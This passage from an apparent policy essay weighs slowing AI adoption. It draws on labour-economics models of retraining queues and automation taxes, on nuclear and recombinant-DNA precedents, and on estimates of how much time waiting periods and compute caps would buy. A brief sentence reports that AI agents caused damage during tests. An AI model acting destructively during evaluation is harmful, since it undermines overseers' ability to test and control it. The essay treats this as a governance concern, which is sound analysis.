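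Robert Allen's *Engels' Pause* (2009) describes a slower change that still went badly for workers. In Britain between 1800 and 1840, output per worker rose by 37% while real wages stagnated and the rate of profit doubled. Wages began to keep pace with productivity only after the middle of the century. Output per worker grew by only about 0.8% a year over those forty years, so even a gradual transition can leave two generations of workers with little gain in wages.

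Allen thinks new machines raised the demand for capital, and that the resulting profits paid for more factories. If so, slower industrialisation might have made the start of the pause in wage growth less severe but also made the pause last longer. Historians still dispute the wage figures, and Gregory Clark's estimates show earlier gains. War and population growth also affected wages, so Allen's comparison cannot isolate the effect of machines, let alone the effect of how quickly they were adopted.

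### What the figures for young workers show

Studies from 2026 differ on whether AI is already reducing young people's employment. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen at Stanford found in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (August 2026) that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most AI-exposed occupations was 19% below that of their peers. The Banque de France reported in *Generative AI* (October 2026) that French employers had cut permanent hiring of young people more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but it found no discernible fall in total headcount.

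In Canada, youth hiring also fell in occupations with little exposure to AI, which suggests that something other than AI was at least partly responsible. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (November 2026).

These results could all be correct, because countries and occupations differ. None of them shows whether the same adoption would have done less harm at a slower pace. The French figures suggest that if employers adjusted gradually, the harm would fall on school-leavers and graduates. A firm that shrinks by not replacing people who leave spares its existing staff but offers fewer entry-level jobs.

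### Retraining queues

Levy Yeyati (2026), in *Too fast to adjust*, tests speed directly. In his model, AI eventually replaces the same amount of work whether adoption is fast or slow. Displaced workers must retrain before they can take other jobs, and the retraining system has limited teachers and places. The number who finish each year is

M = Z(1 − e^(−ρU/Z)),

where U is the number of people waiting, Z is the most the system can handle in a year, and ρ is the rate at which people would finish if there were no queue. When few people are waiting, doubling their number nearly doubles the number who finish. When many are waiting, extra people just make the queue longer, and some give up and leave the labour force, for example by claiming disability benefits or retiring early.

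Levy Yeyati compares two transitions. Adoption takes 14.6 years to rise from 10% to 90% of its final level in the slower one, and 4.4 years in the faster one. In the slower case, at most about 2.6% of the workforce loses its jobs in a year, and he sets retraining capacity to match. His equations imply a peak of almost 9% in the faster case. The share of displaced workers who leave the labour force permanently rises from 8% in the slower case to 26% in the faster one.

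The 8% comes from data on displaced workers, and the 26% comes from a simulation. A faster transition also brings AI's benefits sooner. Levy Yeyati calculates that the benefits of speed outweigh its harms if AI eventually raises labour productivity by more than 7.2%, or by more than 12% when counting only market output and giving no value to free time. Someone who expects AI to double productivity could therefore accept his model and still prefer the fast transition. However, his calculation adds up everyone's gains and losses without giving extra weight to the people who lose their jobs.

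Firms have little reason to take the queue into account. At the peak of the slower transition, one more lost job costs the other people in the queue the equivalent of 1.29 years of average earnings, because they all wait longer. The employer pays none of this, so it may automate sooner than would be best for society.

### Taxing automation while workers move

Lehr and Restrepo ask whether a government should discourage the use of a new technology while workers leave the jobs it disrupts. Their optimal tax rate is a sum over groups of workers:

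τ = Σ (ℓw/m) × (χ/χ̄ − 1) × (−∂ln w/∂ln k).

The first factor is a group's total wages divided by spending on the technology. The second is how much more an extra dollar is worth to that group than to the average person, and the third is how much using more of the technology lowers the group's wages. Suppose a group's wages equal spending on the technology, a dollar is worth 50% more to its members than to the average person, and using 1% more of the technology lowers their wages by 0.1%. The group adds 1 × 0.5 × 0.1, or 5 percentage points, to the tax. As its members find other work, their wages in the old job count for less in the calculation, and the tax falls to zero.

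For the automation of routine jobs in the United States, the formula gives a tax of 7.5–10% from 1985 to 1995, falling to about 1% by 2020. Lehr and Restrepo also apply it to Colombia, which cut its effective tariffs by 37.5% over two years starting in 1990. They estimate that about 3% of workers in the industries that lost protection could leave each year, and conclude that a quarter of the original tariff should have remained in 2000. The quick cut would have made sense if 20% could have left each year.

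Their argument supports slowing the use of a technology much more than slowing its invention. A small tax prevents only the uses that were barely worthwhile, and it raises money the government can distribute. If the technology improves more slowly, every use of it is less productive, and the government gains no revenue. Lehr and Restrepo found no benefit from slower progress in either routine automation or Chinese competition, even without a tax. With the best tax, faster progress always helps in their model, because the government can raise the tax if adoption is too quick.

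This seriously weakens the case for slowing the training of frontier models mainly to protect jobs. A tax on AI that replaces workers would protect jobs more directly, though it would do nothing about cyberattacks or loss of control. Governments would also have to distinguish AI that replaces workers from AI that helps them, and adjust the tax as quickly as the models improved.

*Inefficient Automation* (Beraja and Zorzi, 2024) finds that automation can be too fast even for a government that cares only about efficiency. A displaced worker expects to earn more after finding a new job and would like to borrow until then. If the search takes a long time and banks will not lend enough, the worker has to cut spending severely. Firms compare present and future profits using the market interest rate, so they ignore how badly such workers need income now. The problem disappears if workers can either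 change jobs immediately or borrow freely.

In one model of the American economy, automation gets halfway to its final level in 16 years without intervention, and the best policy, a tax on automation, stretches this to 22. The tax starts at about 5%, rises to 7% over a decade and disappears by about year 25. Displaced workers gain the equivalent of a 0.80% rise in consumption, while other workers lose 0.19% and new generations lose 0.08%. The overall gain is 0.20%.

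That is a small benefit for a slower transition. An earlier version of Beraja and Zorzi's paper estimated it at 4%, so the result depends heavily on the model's design. The argument may also be weaker for language models than for industrial robots, because language models tend to affect better-paid professionals, who can more easily borrow or live off savings.

### Waiting to learn about the danger

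Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, give a different reason to go slowly, which is that nobody yet knows how harmful the technology is. In their model, it may eventually cause a disaster, and industries that use it may be unable to switch back. Mass unemployment is among their examples, along with disinformation and cyberattacks. An industry should adopt the technology only when

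yearly gain > μ × λ × η × loss.

Here μ is the probability that the technology is dangerous, λ is the yearly rate at which the disaster would strike if it is, η is the chance that the industry could not switch back, and the loss is the harm from being stuck with the technology.

Suppose that an industry would gain $2 billion a year from adopting a new technology. If a disaster struck, the industry would have a 50% chance of being unable to switch back, which would cost it $100 billion. People think there is a 50% chance that the technology is dangerous, in which case disaster would strike at a rate of 20% a year. The expected loss is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5 × $100 billion, or $5 billion a year, which exceeds the gain, so the industry should wait. Each year without a disaster makes it less likely that the technology is dangerous. After about seven years, the probability has fallen to 20% and the expected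 loss to $2 billion a year, and adoption begins to pay. This example keeps the gains and losses constant, but in the full model they grow as the technology improves.

Acemoglu and Lensman find that when the possible damage is large, a technology that improves faster should eventually spread more slowly, because its misuse would do more harm and because a short delay matters less when most of the benefits lie in the future. They assume that society learns about the danger at the same rate however many industries use the technology. If people learn mainly from use, as OpenAI argued in defence of frequent releases, they learn less by waiting.

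Trials offer a compromise. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) propose that a regulator first decide whether to release a system immediately or test it in a controlled setting, then use the test results to approve or withdraw it. Such a trial could reveal that a model gives dangerous medical advice, but it would provide much less evidence about what happens to a town when all its employers adopt the model at the same time.

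### If there is no other work

The result of the worked example is very different if AI can also do the jobs that displaced workers would have moved into. All 100,000 jobs eventually disappear, however slow the transition, and no other work replaces them. Spreading the losses over ten years instead of one keeps the average worker employed four and a half years longer. If 3,000 workers would have retired each year anyway, retirements would account for 30,000 of the losses over ten years, but only 3,000 over one. Slower change would still help, but 70,000 people would need another source of income.

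In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), the unemployment rate approaches half the workforce if AI creates no new tasks for people and most of those it displaces become unemployed. If new tasks keep pace with automation and fewer displaced people stay unemployed, the rate settles at 10–20% after a higher peak. The simulation cannot show which case is more realistic, because its author chose how many displaced workers would become unemployed.

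Slowing AI could also delay the creation of new jobs. Suppose that stretching the losses over five years halves the number of people who can find other work each year, to 10,000, because AI would have created much of that work. Unemployment then peaks at 50,000 and takes another five years to clear. This adds up to 250,000 worker-years of unemployment, compared with 200,000 in the one-year transition. The risk is smaller if most new jobs come from sources that a slowdown wouldn't affect, such as an ageing population's need for care.

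A faster transition can also make displaced workers less likely to find new jobs, as in Levy Yeyati's account, where workers give up when the queue is long. A government deciding whether to slow AI would therefore need to know where new jobs are coming from as well as how fast old ones are disappearing.

### Slowing, income support and retraining

Each model gives conditions under which slower adoption helps and others under which a different policy would do better:

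| Model | Slower adoption helps if | Another approach is better if |
|---|---|---|
| Levy Yeyati | Job losses outrun retraining | Training places can grow in time, or the productivity gain justifies the speed |
| Lehr and Restrepo | Workers move slowly and officials cannot identify those who lost out | The government can pay those workers directly |
| Beraja and Zorzi | Workers move slowly and cannot borrow enough | Transfers can fully replace the borrowing |
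| Acemoglu and Lensman | Serious harm is possible and hard to reverse | The harm is unlikely or easy to reverse |

Governments have done badly at paying displaced workers directly, though it sounds simpler than slowing a technology. In the United States, the Trade Adjustment Assistance programme was for workers who lost their jobs to foreign competition. Officials had to certify that trade had caused each loss, which was expensive and often subjective. Lehr and Restrepo cite an estimate that for every dollar workers lost to trade, payments from the programme rose by less than one cent. AI would make certification harder, since an employer might stop hiring or reorganise several jobs at once.

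Governments can avoid the problem by supporting everyone whose income falls, whatever the cause. Such support also reaches people who have chosen to work less, so Lehr and Restrepo recommend combining a more generous safety net with a temporary tax on automation. This support could be expensive. Beraja and Zorzi calculate that, to help as much as their tax does, wage supplements would have to be worth about $20,000 to the average displaced worker.

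*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) argues that income support for displaced workers would also sustain demand, since workers who lose their wages stop buying what firms sell. If ten equal firms share a market, each bears only a tenth of the lost sales its automation causes, so all of them automate too much. A tax equal to the other nine-tenths corrects this. Income support might weaken the incentive to retrain, so the paper suggests generous support at first and retraining in the longer run.

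Retraining is useful only if it leads to suitable jobs. *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026) finds that taxing AI becomes worthwhile once office workers start to consider switching to manual jobs. A bookkeeper can train as an electrician, but if robots later take over manual work as well, retraining again may not lead to a job. Income support would then have to last much longer.

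Retraining also needs more advance time than income support. In 2020, the American government began sending pandemic payments within about three weeks of passing the relief law. Colleges need years to hire teachers, and students need years to qualify as nurses or electricians. A slowdown would therefore do more for retraining than for income support, as long as colleges and employers used the time to add training places.

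## What nuclear weapons and genetic engineering show about restraint

Scientists and governments have tried to hold back dangerous technologies before. People who want to slow AI often cite the atomic bomb, because it arrived long before the world had rules for it. Their opponents cite it too, as evidence that rivals will race to build any technology that is powerful enough.

The German chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered nuclear fission, the splitting of an atom's nucleus, in December 1938. The United States began its full-scale effort to build a bomb, the Manhattan Project, in 1942. It bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, less than seven years after the discovery of fission. The main treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, opened for signature in July 1968, about 23 years after the bombings.

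By June 1946, ten months after Hiroshima, diplomats were discussing a detailed plan for international control of atomic energy, but they could not agree on it. The 23 years between Hiroshima and the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty look like an extreme case of Ogburn's cultural lag, but diplomats did not need that long to draft a treaty. If the bomb had arrived more slowly, the extra years would have helped only by making agreement easier.

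### Why the bomb came so quickly

American work on the atomic bomb was slow at first. The philosopher Toby Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, divides the work into three years of minor government commitment (about $15 million) and three years of major commitment from September 1942 (about $1.8 billion). During the first period, the chairman of the government's uranium committee received a British report on how to build a bomb and filed it without showing it to his scientists. The physicist Mark Oliphant flew from Britain to find out why nobody had replied.

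After that, the government spent heavily to get the bomb quickly. The Manhattan Project employed about 125,000 people at its peak, and in 1944 it used about 0.4% of America's GDP. Its managers developed a uranium bomb and a plutonium bomb at the same time and tried several methods of enriching uranium at once, so that one failure would not hold up the rest. The entire programme was expensive for a weapons project, but it cost only about as much as nine days of American war spending.

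Many of the scientists worked on the bomb because they feared Germany would build one. Germany never got a reactor to sustain a chain reaction. Half of its prominent nuclear physicists had emigrated after Hitler came to power, and in 1942 the government decided against a full-scale programme. The Allies did surprisingly little spying on German nuclear research until after the D-Day landings in 1944. Albert Einstein, who had signed a letter urging President Roosevelt to act, later said he "would have done nothing" if he had known Germany would fail. Ord thinks it was still reasonable to race, given what the scientists knew. But better spying would have cost far less than the race did, and it might have shown that the Americans had more time.

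By the end of 1944, Allied investigators in Europe had good evidence that Germany had no bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat then left the Manhattan Project, the only scientist known to have quit for that reason. Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the Los Alamos laboratory, later testified that his staff never worked harder than in the period after Germany surrendered in May 1945.

By then the project had other justifications. American leaders hoped to avoid an invasion of Japan, which they expected to kill more people than the bombs would. Some also wanted to end the war before the Soviet Union could claim a share in the occupation of Japan, and to strengthen the American position in Europe. James Byrnes, who was about to become secretary of state, argued that Congress would want to know what it had got for two billion dollars. Rotblat thought that many of his colleagues simply wanted to see whether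 the bomb would work.

AI companies now justify their speed partly by pointing to China. But they might not slow down even if China fell far behind, because investors, customers and their researchers' curiosity would still give them reasons to move fast.

### What the scientists tried to change

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, five years before anyone understood fission. He foresaw a bomb and kept the idea secret. In 1939 he asked other physicists not to publish work that could help Germany. Enrico Fermi reluctantly agreed, but Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris published two papers, in March and April, with evidence that a chain reaction was possible. German officials held a secret meeting on fission a week after the second paper.

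Szilard persuaded Fermi to withhold his finding that graphite worked well in a reactor. German physicists had measured graphite wrongly, so they depended on heavy water from a plant in Norway, which the Allies repeatedly sabotaged. Fermi's secrecy may have made little difference, because Soviet physicists published an accurate measurement of graphite in 1940 and the Germans apparently overlooked it. Secrecy also tipped off Soviet scientists, who guessed that the Americans were working on a bomb when well-known physicists stopped publishing.

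*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reports Katja Grace's conclusion that Szilard's campaign had limited or ambiguous success at best. Szilard was also trying to slow Germany, not the technology, and he helped write Einstein's letter to Roosevelt.

In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged the Allies to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb before using it, so that the countries could control it together and avoid an arms race. By Ord's account he won over Roosevelt, but Winston Churchill dismissed the idea, and that September the two leaders agreed to keep the bomb secret and have Bohr watched. Soviet spies were already sending Moscow thousands of pages about the bomb, so the Allies had less to lose from openness than they thought, though nobody knows whether Stalin would have cooperated.

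In June 1945, seven of the project's scientists in Chicago, including Szilard, made a last attempt to influence how the government would use the bomb. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) asked officials to treat its use as a matter of "long-range national policy rather than military expediency" (quoted in Vaynman, 2005). The scientists wanted the United States to demonstrate the bomb in an uninhabited place, because a surprise attack would destroy the trust that international control required. They also warned that other countries might have nuclear bombs within ten years (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, *The Franck Report*, 2017), and the Soviet Union had one four years later.

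Ten days before the scientists finished their report, a government committee had recommended using the bomb on Japan without warning. A panel that included Fermi and Oppenheimer concluded that no demonstration would make Japan surrender. In July, Szilard and 69 others signed a petition to President Truman, who never received it.

The scientists had seen the danger for years, but in 1941 the official overseeing their work told them to leave policy to others. Truman learned the details of the project only when he became president in April 1945. Most legislators and the public learned of the bomb when it destroyed Hiroshima. Because of this secrecy, the years of development gave society almost no time to prepare. A slower project would not have given it more time unless the government had also been more open. Likewise, slowing AI that companies develop and use only internally would not give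 society more time to prepare unless the companies were also more open.

### From the Baruch Plan to the Non-Proliferation Treaty

After the war, American officials seriously considered giving up their monopoly on nuclear weapons. In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented the United Nations with an American plan under which an international authority would own the world's uranium and run all dangerous nuclear work. The authority could punish violators, and no country could veto the punishment. But the United States would hand over its bombs only after the controls were in place, while the Soviet Union wanted it to destroy them first.

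Boudreaux and colleagues, whom Hatz cites, think the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. Zaidi and Dafoe also blame growing hostility between the two countries, fears about sovereignty, secrecy and American domestic politics. Marginal Revolution's *Lessons from the Baruch Plan for Nuclear Weapons* (2023) reprints Zaidi and Dafoe's conclusion that support for such radical schemes can be broad but also "tenuous and cynical".

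A leader and a follower will always have trouble deciding who gives up what first. Plan A would partly avoid this by having the United States and China raise their capability limits together, although the Americans would keep more compute.

Developing the bomb more slowly might have removed the problem in another way. *Reflections on Making the Atomic Bomb* argues that without the Manhattan Project the bomb would have arrived several years later, probably in several countries at about the same time. Countries might then have found it easier to agree, since none would have had a monopoly to protect. But war might also have been more likely, because each would have feared that another would strike first.

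Scientists tried again after the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. That October, a committee under Oppenheimer advised the American government not to develop the hydrogen bomb, which could be hundreds of times more powerful than an atomic bomb. Two members, Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted the United States to invite other countries to join it in promising never to build one. American instruments would probably have detected a Soviet test, so the promise would have been fairly easy to check.

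Truman ordered development to continue in January 1950 without making the offer. The United States tested a hydrogen bomb in 1952, and the Soviet Union tested a partial version in 1953 and a true one in 1955. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet weapon, later wrote that his government would have taken American restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness. His account is good evidence that the offer would have failed under Stalin. But American scientists had no workable design until 1951, so spending a few months pursuing the offer would have delayed them little.

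By early November 1958, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had suspended nuclear testing while they negotiated a ban. The moratorium lasted almost three years without a treaty. The Soviet Union ended it in September 1961 with a series of tests it had prepared in advance, including the largest explosion ever made. The United States resumed testing two weeks later, and in 1962 the nuclear powers carried out 178 tests, more than in any other year. The moratorium spared people much radioactive fallout, but a rush of testing followed, and critics of an AI pause fear a similar rush in AI development.

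Fallout also led to the first lasting agreement. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb exploded with three times the force its designers had predicted and contaminated islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Public opposition to testing grew, and the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 made both superpowers more willing to negotiate. In 1963 they and Britain banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They left out underground tests because they couldn't agree on inspections. The treaty reduced fallout but didn't stop weapons development, and the United States carried out more tests after it than before.

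By then, American officials expected nuclear weapons to spread quickly. President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* quotes a forecast by his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, that eight more countries might acquire them by 1973. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them and to accept inspections, in return for help with civilian nuclear power and a promise by the five nuclear powers to work towards disarmament.

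The treaty has limited the spread of nuclear weapons far better than Kennedy expected. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, counts only ten countries that have ever had them, including South Africa, which dismantled its arsenal. But the treaty did not stop the existing nuclear powers from building more, and the world's stockpile rose to about 70,000 warheads in the 1980s. Boudreaux and colleagues think the superpowers could agree to the treaty only because each had become vulnerable to the other and both wanted to keep the weapons from spreading. These shared interests mattered more to the agreement than the time since Hiroshima.

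### What remains after New START

New START, the last treaty limiting the American and Russian arsenals, expired on 5 February 2026. It had capped each country at 1,550 deployed warheads, according to RAND's *New START's Expiration Will Make the World Less Safe* (2026). *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) described a reported informal understanding that neither country would do anything drastic for six months, a period that ended in August.

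In November, Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen and promised to discuss nuclear risks, but The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they set no timetable. China still refuses to negotiate three-way reductions because its arsenal is much smaller. The Soviet Union objected to Baruch's plan on similar grounds, and a country behind in AI could object to a slowdown for the same reason.

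The Non-Proliferation Treaty and the 1963 test ban remain in force. A broader test ban from 1996 never took effect, but only North Korea has tested a nuclear weapon since 1998.

Good Authority's *Good to Know* notes that New START's expiry ended nearly half a century of arms control treaties between Washington and Moscow. Two hostile governments had accepted limits for much longer than the ten years Plan A requires. However, those treaties limited weapons that both countries already had in large numbers, and did not require either country to delay inventing something that might give it a decisive advantage.

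### Seven months to make rules for genetic engineering

Biologists had more success with a short delay. In the early 1970s they learned to combine DNA from different organisms, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some feared that modified bacteria could escape from a laboratory and cause cancer. In July 1974 a committee led by the American biochemist Paul Berg asked scientists worldwide to stop certain experiments until they better understood the risks. Vermeer cites Berg's recollection that every university and company observed the moratorium.

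In February 1975 about 140 people, mostly scientists but also lawyers, journalists and officials, met at Asilomar in California. They agreed to resume most of the research, but to do the riskier experiments in more secure laboratories with weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. They also agreed not to do the most dangerous experiments. The National Institutes of Health, which funded much American biology, issued detailed rules in June 1976.

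The delay did little harm. Patients began to receive insulin made by modified bacteria in 1982, and regulators relaxed many of the rules as the accidents scientists had feared did not happen. Nobody can say how much of that safety came from the rules and how much from the bacteria being less dangerous than expected.

The circumstances were unusually favourable for restraint. Few laboratories could do the experiments, and many depended on the same public funders. The scientists mostly agreed about the risks, and the conference concentrated on laboratory safety, where experts could find technical solutions. It largely set aside weapons and the ethics of altering human genes.

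That omission mattered because the Soviet government was setting up Biopreparat, a secret biological weapons programme that would use genetic engineering, even as five Soviet scientists attended and joined the consensus. The moratorium worked among scientists who wanted to publish, but it couldn't restrain a state that was hiding its work.

Later biologists found it harder to agree on restraint. In 2015 scientists called for a moratorium on editing the genes of human embryos that would become babies. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of the first gene-edited babies. Several colleagues had known of his plans and had not stopped him. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. When some scientists called for a new moratorium in 2019, others called it unnecessary. Vermeer attributes the difference partly to the ethical disagreement and partly to the larger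 number of people and commercial interests involved.

### The pause on risky virus research

In October 2014, the American government tried a different kind of pause by stopping new funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or contagious. Three years earlier, two research teams had made bird flu viruses that could spread through the air between ferrets, and several accidents had occurred at government laboratories in 2014. The pause initially affected about 20 existing projects, though officials later let roughly half continue.

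During the pause, officials commissioned a study of the risks and benefits and consulted an advisory board. In December 2017 they ended it and required a special panel to review the most dangerous proposals before the government funded them. But the panel examined only a few projects in the following years. Critics said the definition of dangerous research was too narrow and the process too secretive. The rules also didn't cover privately funded or foreign work. In May 2025 Trump ordered another pause while his administration wrote stricter rules.

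The first pause lasted more than four times as long as the one before Asilomar but settled less. Although it produced a procedure, scientists still disagreed about which experiments were worth the risk. Regulators could also struggle to decide which models Amodei's waiting period covers. More time alone would not settle that question if companies and regulators disagreed about what counted as dangerous.

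### How closely AI resembles these cases

Hatz reviewed 43 works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for AI. Many propose something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, the body that inspects civilian nuclear facilities. Others adapt nuclear deterrence, with the threat that rivals could sabotage a country's data centres deterring it from trying to dominate others with AI. Hatz thinks such comparisons can be useful even when the technologies differ, partly because they show which policies would fail.

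Others reject the nuclear model. Chatham House's *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (2023) argues that the technologies are too different. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn agree in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025). They argue that AI has far more uses than nuclear technology and that its ingredients are harder to control. They also argue that even one crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, while a slightly better AI model is usually only slightly more valuable.

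| | Nuclear weapons in 1945 | Recombinant DNA in 1974 | AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could do the work | A few governments | A small scientific community | A few leading companies and many followers |
| Commercial value | Very little | Little as yet | Very large |
| Main physical inputs | Uranium and enormous factories | Ordinary laboratory supplies | Specialised chips and data centres |
| Openness | Secret, but with many spies | Mostly open | Partly secret, partly published |
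| Source of danger | Mainly use | Mainly experiments | Both |

Coordination is easier because only a few companies lead in AI, but the companies behind them limit what coordination can achieve. The five major powers Ord studied all worked on an atomic bomb during the Second World War, and only the United States finished one. A company that falls behind in AI can buy chips, study published methods and learn from its rivals' products, and it doesn't need a wartime government to fund its work.

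A bigger difference is that AI has more commercial value than either technology had when it was restricted. Countries that decided against nuclear weapons did not lose civilian services or businesses as a result, and Genentech, the first important company based on recombinant DNA, was founded only after Asilomar. Companies and investors would lose far more from a long halt to AI. Proposals that leave existing models in use reduce this loss, much as the Non-Proliferation Treaty reduced what countries gave up by allowing civilian nuclear power.

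Chips are AI's closest equivalent to uranium. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) uses nuclear inspections as a guide to checking an AI agreement. But hidden chips are harder to find than hidden uranium because they are not radioactive. A thief can also make copies of a finished model, but not of a bomb. Horowitz and Kahn add that smugglers have already taken large numbers of advanced chips to China.

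Leaks would make it risky to postpone safety work. Historians estimate that spying saved the Soviet Union one or two years in building an atomic bomb. Ord expects important AI ideas to leak within two months to two years, even from a laboratory as secure as Los Alamos. A company therefore could not count on a long lead over its rivals to make its AI safe just before it became extremely powerful. This is a problem for Bostrom's advice to save most of the delay for the end.

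The atomic bomb was dangerous mainly when used, but its designers also worried about testing it. In 1942 Edward Teller suggested that an explosion might ignite the atmosphere. He and his colleagues calculated that it could not, and they were right. But because the project was secret, no outsider could check their work, and the same laboratory's error with the 1954 hydrogen bomb shows that such calculations can go wrong. There is a similar case for letting outsiders examine AI during training, especially since OpenAI's agents did their damage during tests.

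Asilomar is therefore the better comparison for dangers that arise during development, and its success depended on agreement about the risks. Vermeer doubts that an AI moratorium could work without such agreement, and notes that companies promptly ignored the 2023 call for a pause. He thinks an incident that made the danger obvious might change this. However, governments failed to agree on the Baruch Plan even after Hiroshima had made the danger of nuclear weapons obvious.

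Neither precedent is much help in thinking about unemployment. In 1974, few enough laboratories did recombinant DNA experiments that a regulator could count them, but millions of employers will decide whether to replace workers with AI. Inspecting data centres could delay the models those employers use, but a government could not use the inspections to work out how many job losses its economy can absorb in a year.

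## How much time the proposed measures would buy, and whether rivals would comply

Governments that restrict what companies do in their data centres could delay more capable AI by anything from a few days to a decade. The delay depends on which part of the work they restrict and, for delays longer than about a year, on whether China takes part.

### What a waiting period would achieve

The AI Futures Project has made the most detailed estimates. Its model simulates how progress speeds up as AI takes over AI research. On 1 December 2026, Lifland reported how much later two milestones would arrive if companies had to wait before using each new frontier model in research on later ones:

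| Waiting period | Delay until AI can do all AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months |

By the same method, Anthropic's six-week postponement of pretraining delays dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Gould and Bostock also used the group's model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days.

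Lifland calls his assumptions about the 60–90 day rule generous. He assumes it starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model, whereas Amodei's version would cover only significantly more capable models.

All these figures are medians from wide distributions, and they depend on assumptions that nobody can yet check. *AI Takeoff* (2026), a post by ronbodkin, describes a similar model that assumes AI learns more slowly to judge whether a promising test result will be useful in practice. Changing that one assumption moves the date at which AI can do nearly all white-collar work from June 2027 to February 2029. That 20-month difference is four times the longest delay in the table, so a government that imposed a waiting period might never know how much time it had gained.

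### Why six weeks can shrink to a few days

Training is one stage of AI development, and the other stages continue while a company postpones it. Suppose that a company starts a 90-day training run 42 days late:

1. During the wait, researchers keep finding better methods and the company installs more chips. The run now takes 75 days to reach the planned level, so the model is 27 days late instead of 42.
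2. For those 27 days, researchers have to use the older model. If the new one would have made them 10% faster, they do the work that would have taken about 24.5 days with it.
3. Research on the next generation therefore falls behind by about two and a half days.

The numbers only illustrate the mechanism. The loss would be larger if the new model were much better than the old one, but companies also keep improving their existing models, which narrows the difference. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (2026), a post by annawang, proposes restricting the use of new models instead of their training, partly because better methods accumulate while training is paused.

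A waiting period buys more time than a single postponement because it applies to each new model, but a short one still adds little. Häggström assumes, optimistically, that AI will need six more generations to reach the most dangerous levels. Six 14-day waits would then delay it by at most 84 days, and only if all research stopped during each wait.

### Capping research compute

An R&D compute cap limits the share of its computing power that a company may use to make AI more capable. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, give the example of a company that uses 64% of its compute for such research and 19% to serve customers. Under a cap of about 20%, it could use 51% for customers and put more into safety research and detecting misuse. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself,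 by a year.

Simple arithmetic gives a similar result. If a company's compute grows 2.8-fold a year, as ronbodkin assumes, cutting research's share from 64% to 15% leaves researchers with as much compute as they had about 17 months earlier. They would keep what they had learned since, so the delay should be somewhat shorter. But the compute available for research would keep growing along with the total, so Larsen and Dean want governments to use the year to set up something more durable, such as Plan A.

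A cap would also affect how fast existing models spread. In Larsen and Dean's example, the company would have 2.7 times as much compute for customers and would want to sell it. AI would probably become cheaper, so more people could get used to it, but employers could also replace workers with it sooner. A legislature worried mainly about jobs might have to combine the cap with something like Lehr and Restrepo's temporary tax on automation.

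Amodei would rather block a model if it becomes dangerously capable before its safeguards are ready. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, compares this approach to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, when the brakes may be weaker than the driver thinks. Since nobody yet knows how to show convincingly that a very capable model is safe, auditors under heavy pressure to let companies continue might approve dangerous models.

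Westover adds that a company's discoveries can be dangerous even if it never uses the resulting model, because spies may steal them. Giving up research compute now also shows rivals that a company is serious, whereas they would find a promise to stop later hard to believe.

In August, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* was more favourable to safety assessments. It ranked a well-run system of them above a cap, because a cap gains most of its time while models are still fairly weak, and engineers would learn more from extra months with stronger models. A well-run system would also reward companies for choosing safer designs, even expensive ones. Westover mainly objects that nobody can run such a system well yet.

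A cap's timing is less of a drawback when the goal is adaptation. Schools and courts need time before disruptive models arrive, and they can prepare more easily for a slowdown with a known starting date than for one that begins when auditors become alarmed.

The group has also suggested that companies use only models at least nine months old for AI research, which would slow progress less at first and more later. In the post *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026), elifland and romeo judge compute caps to be about as good as such lags or slightly better, and would ideally use both.

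### If compute is the bottleneck

In November 2025, before the recent acceleration, *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimated how slower growth in compute would affect AI capability. It measured capability by METR's time horizon, the length of the software tasks that AI can complete with a 50% success rate.

Their model assumes that companies improve AI in two ways, by using more compute for training and by finding better methods. Finding better methods takes experiments, which also need compute. Slower growth in compute therefore slows both, and the model reduces to

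g = γ(1 + λ/β) × c,

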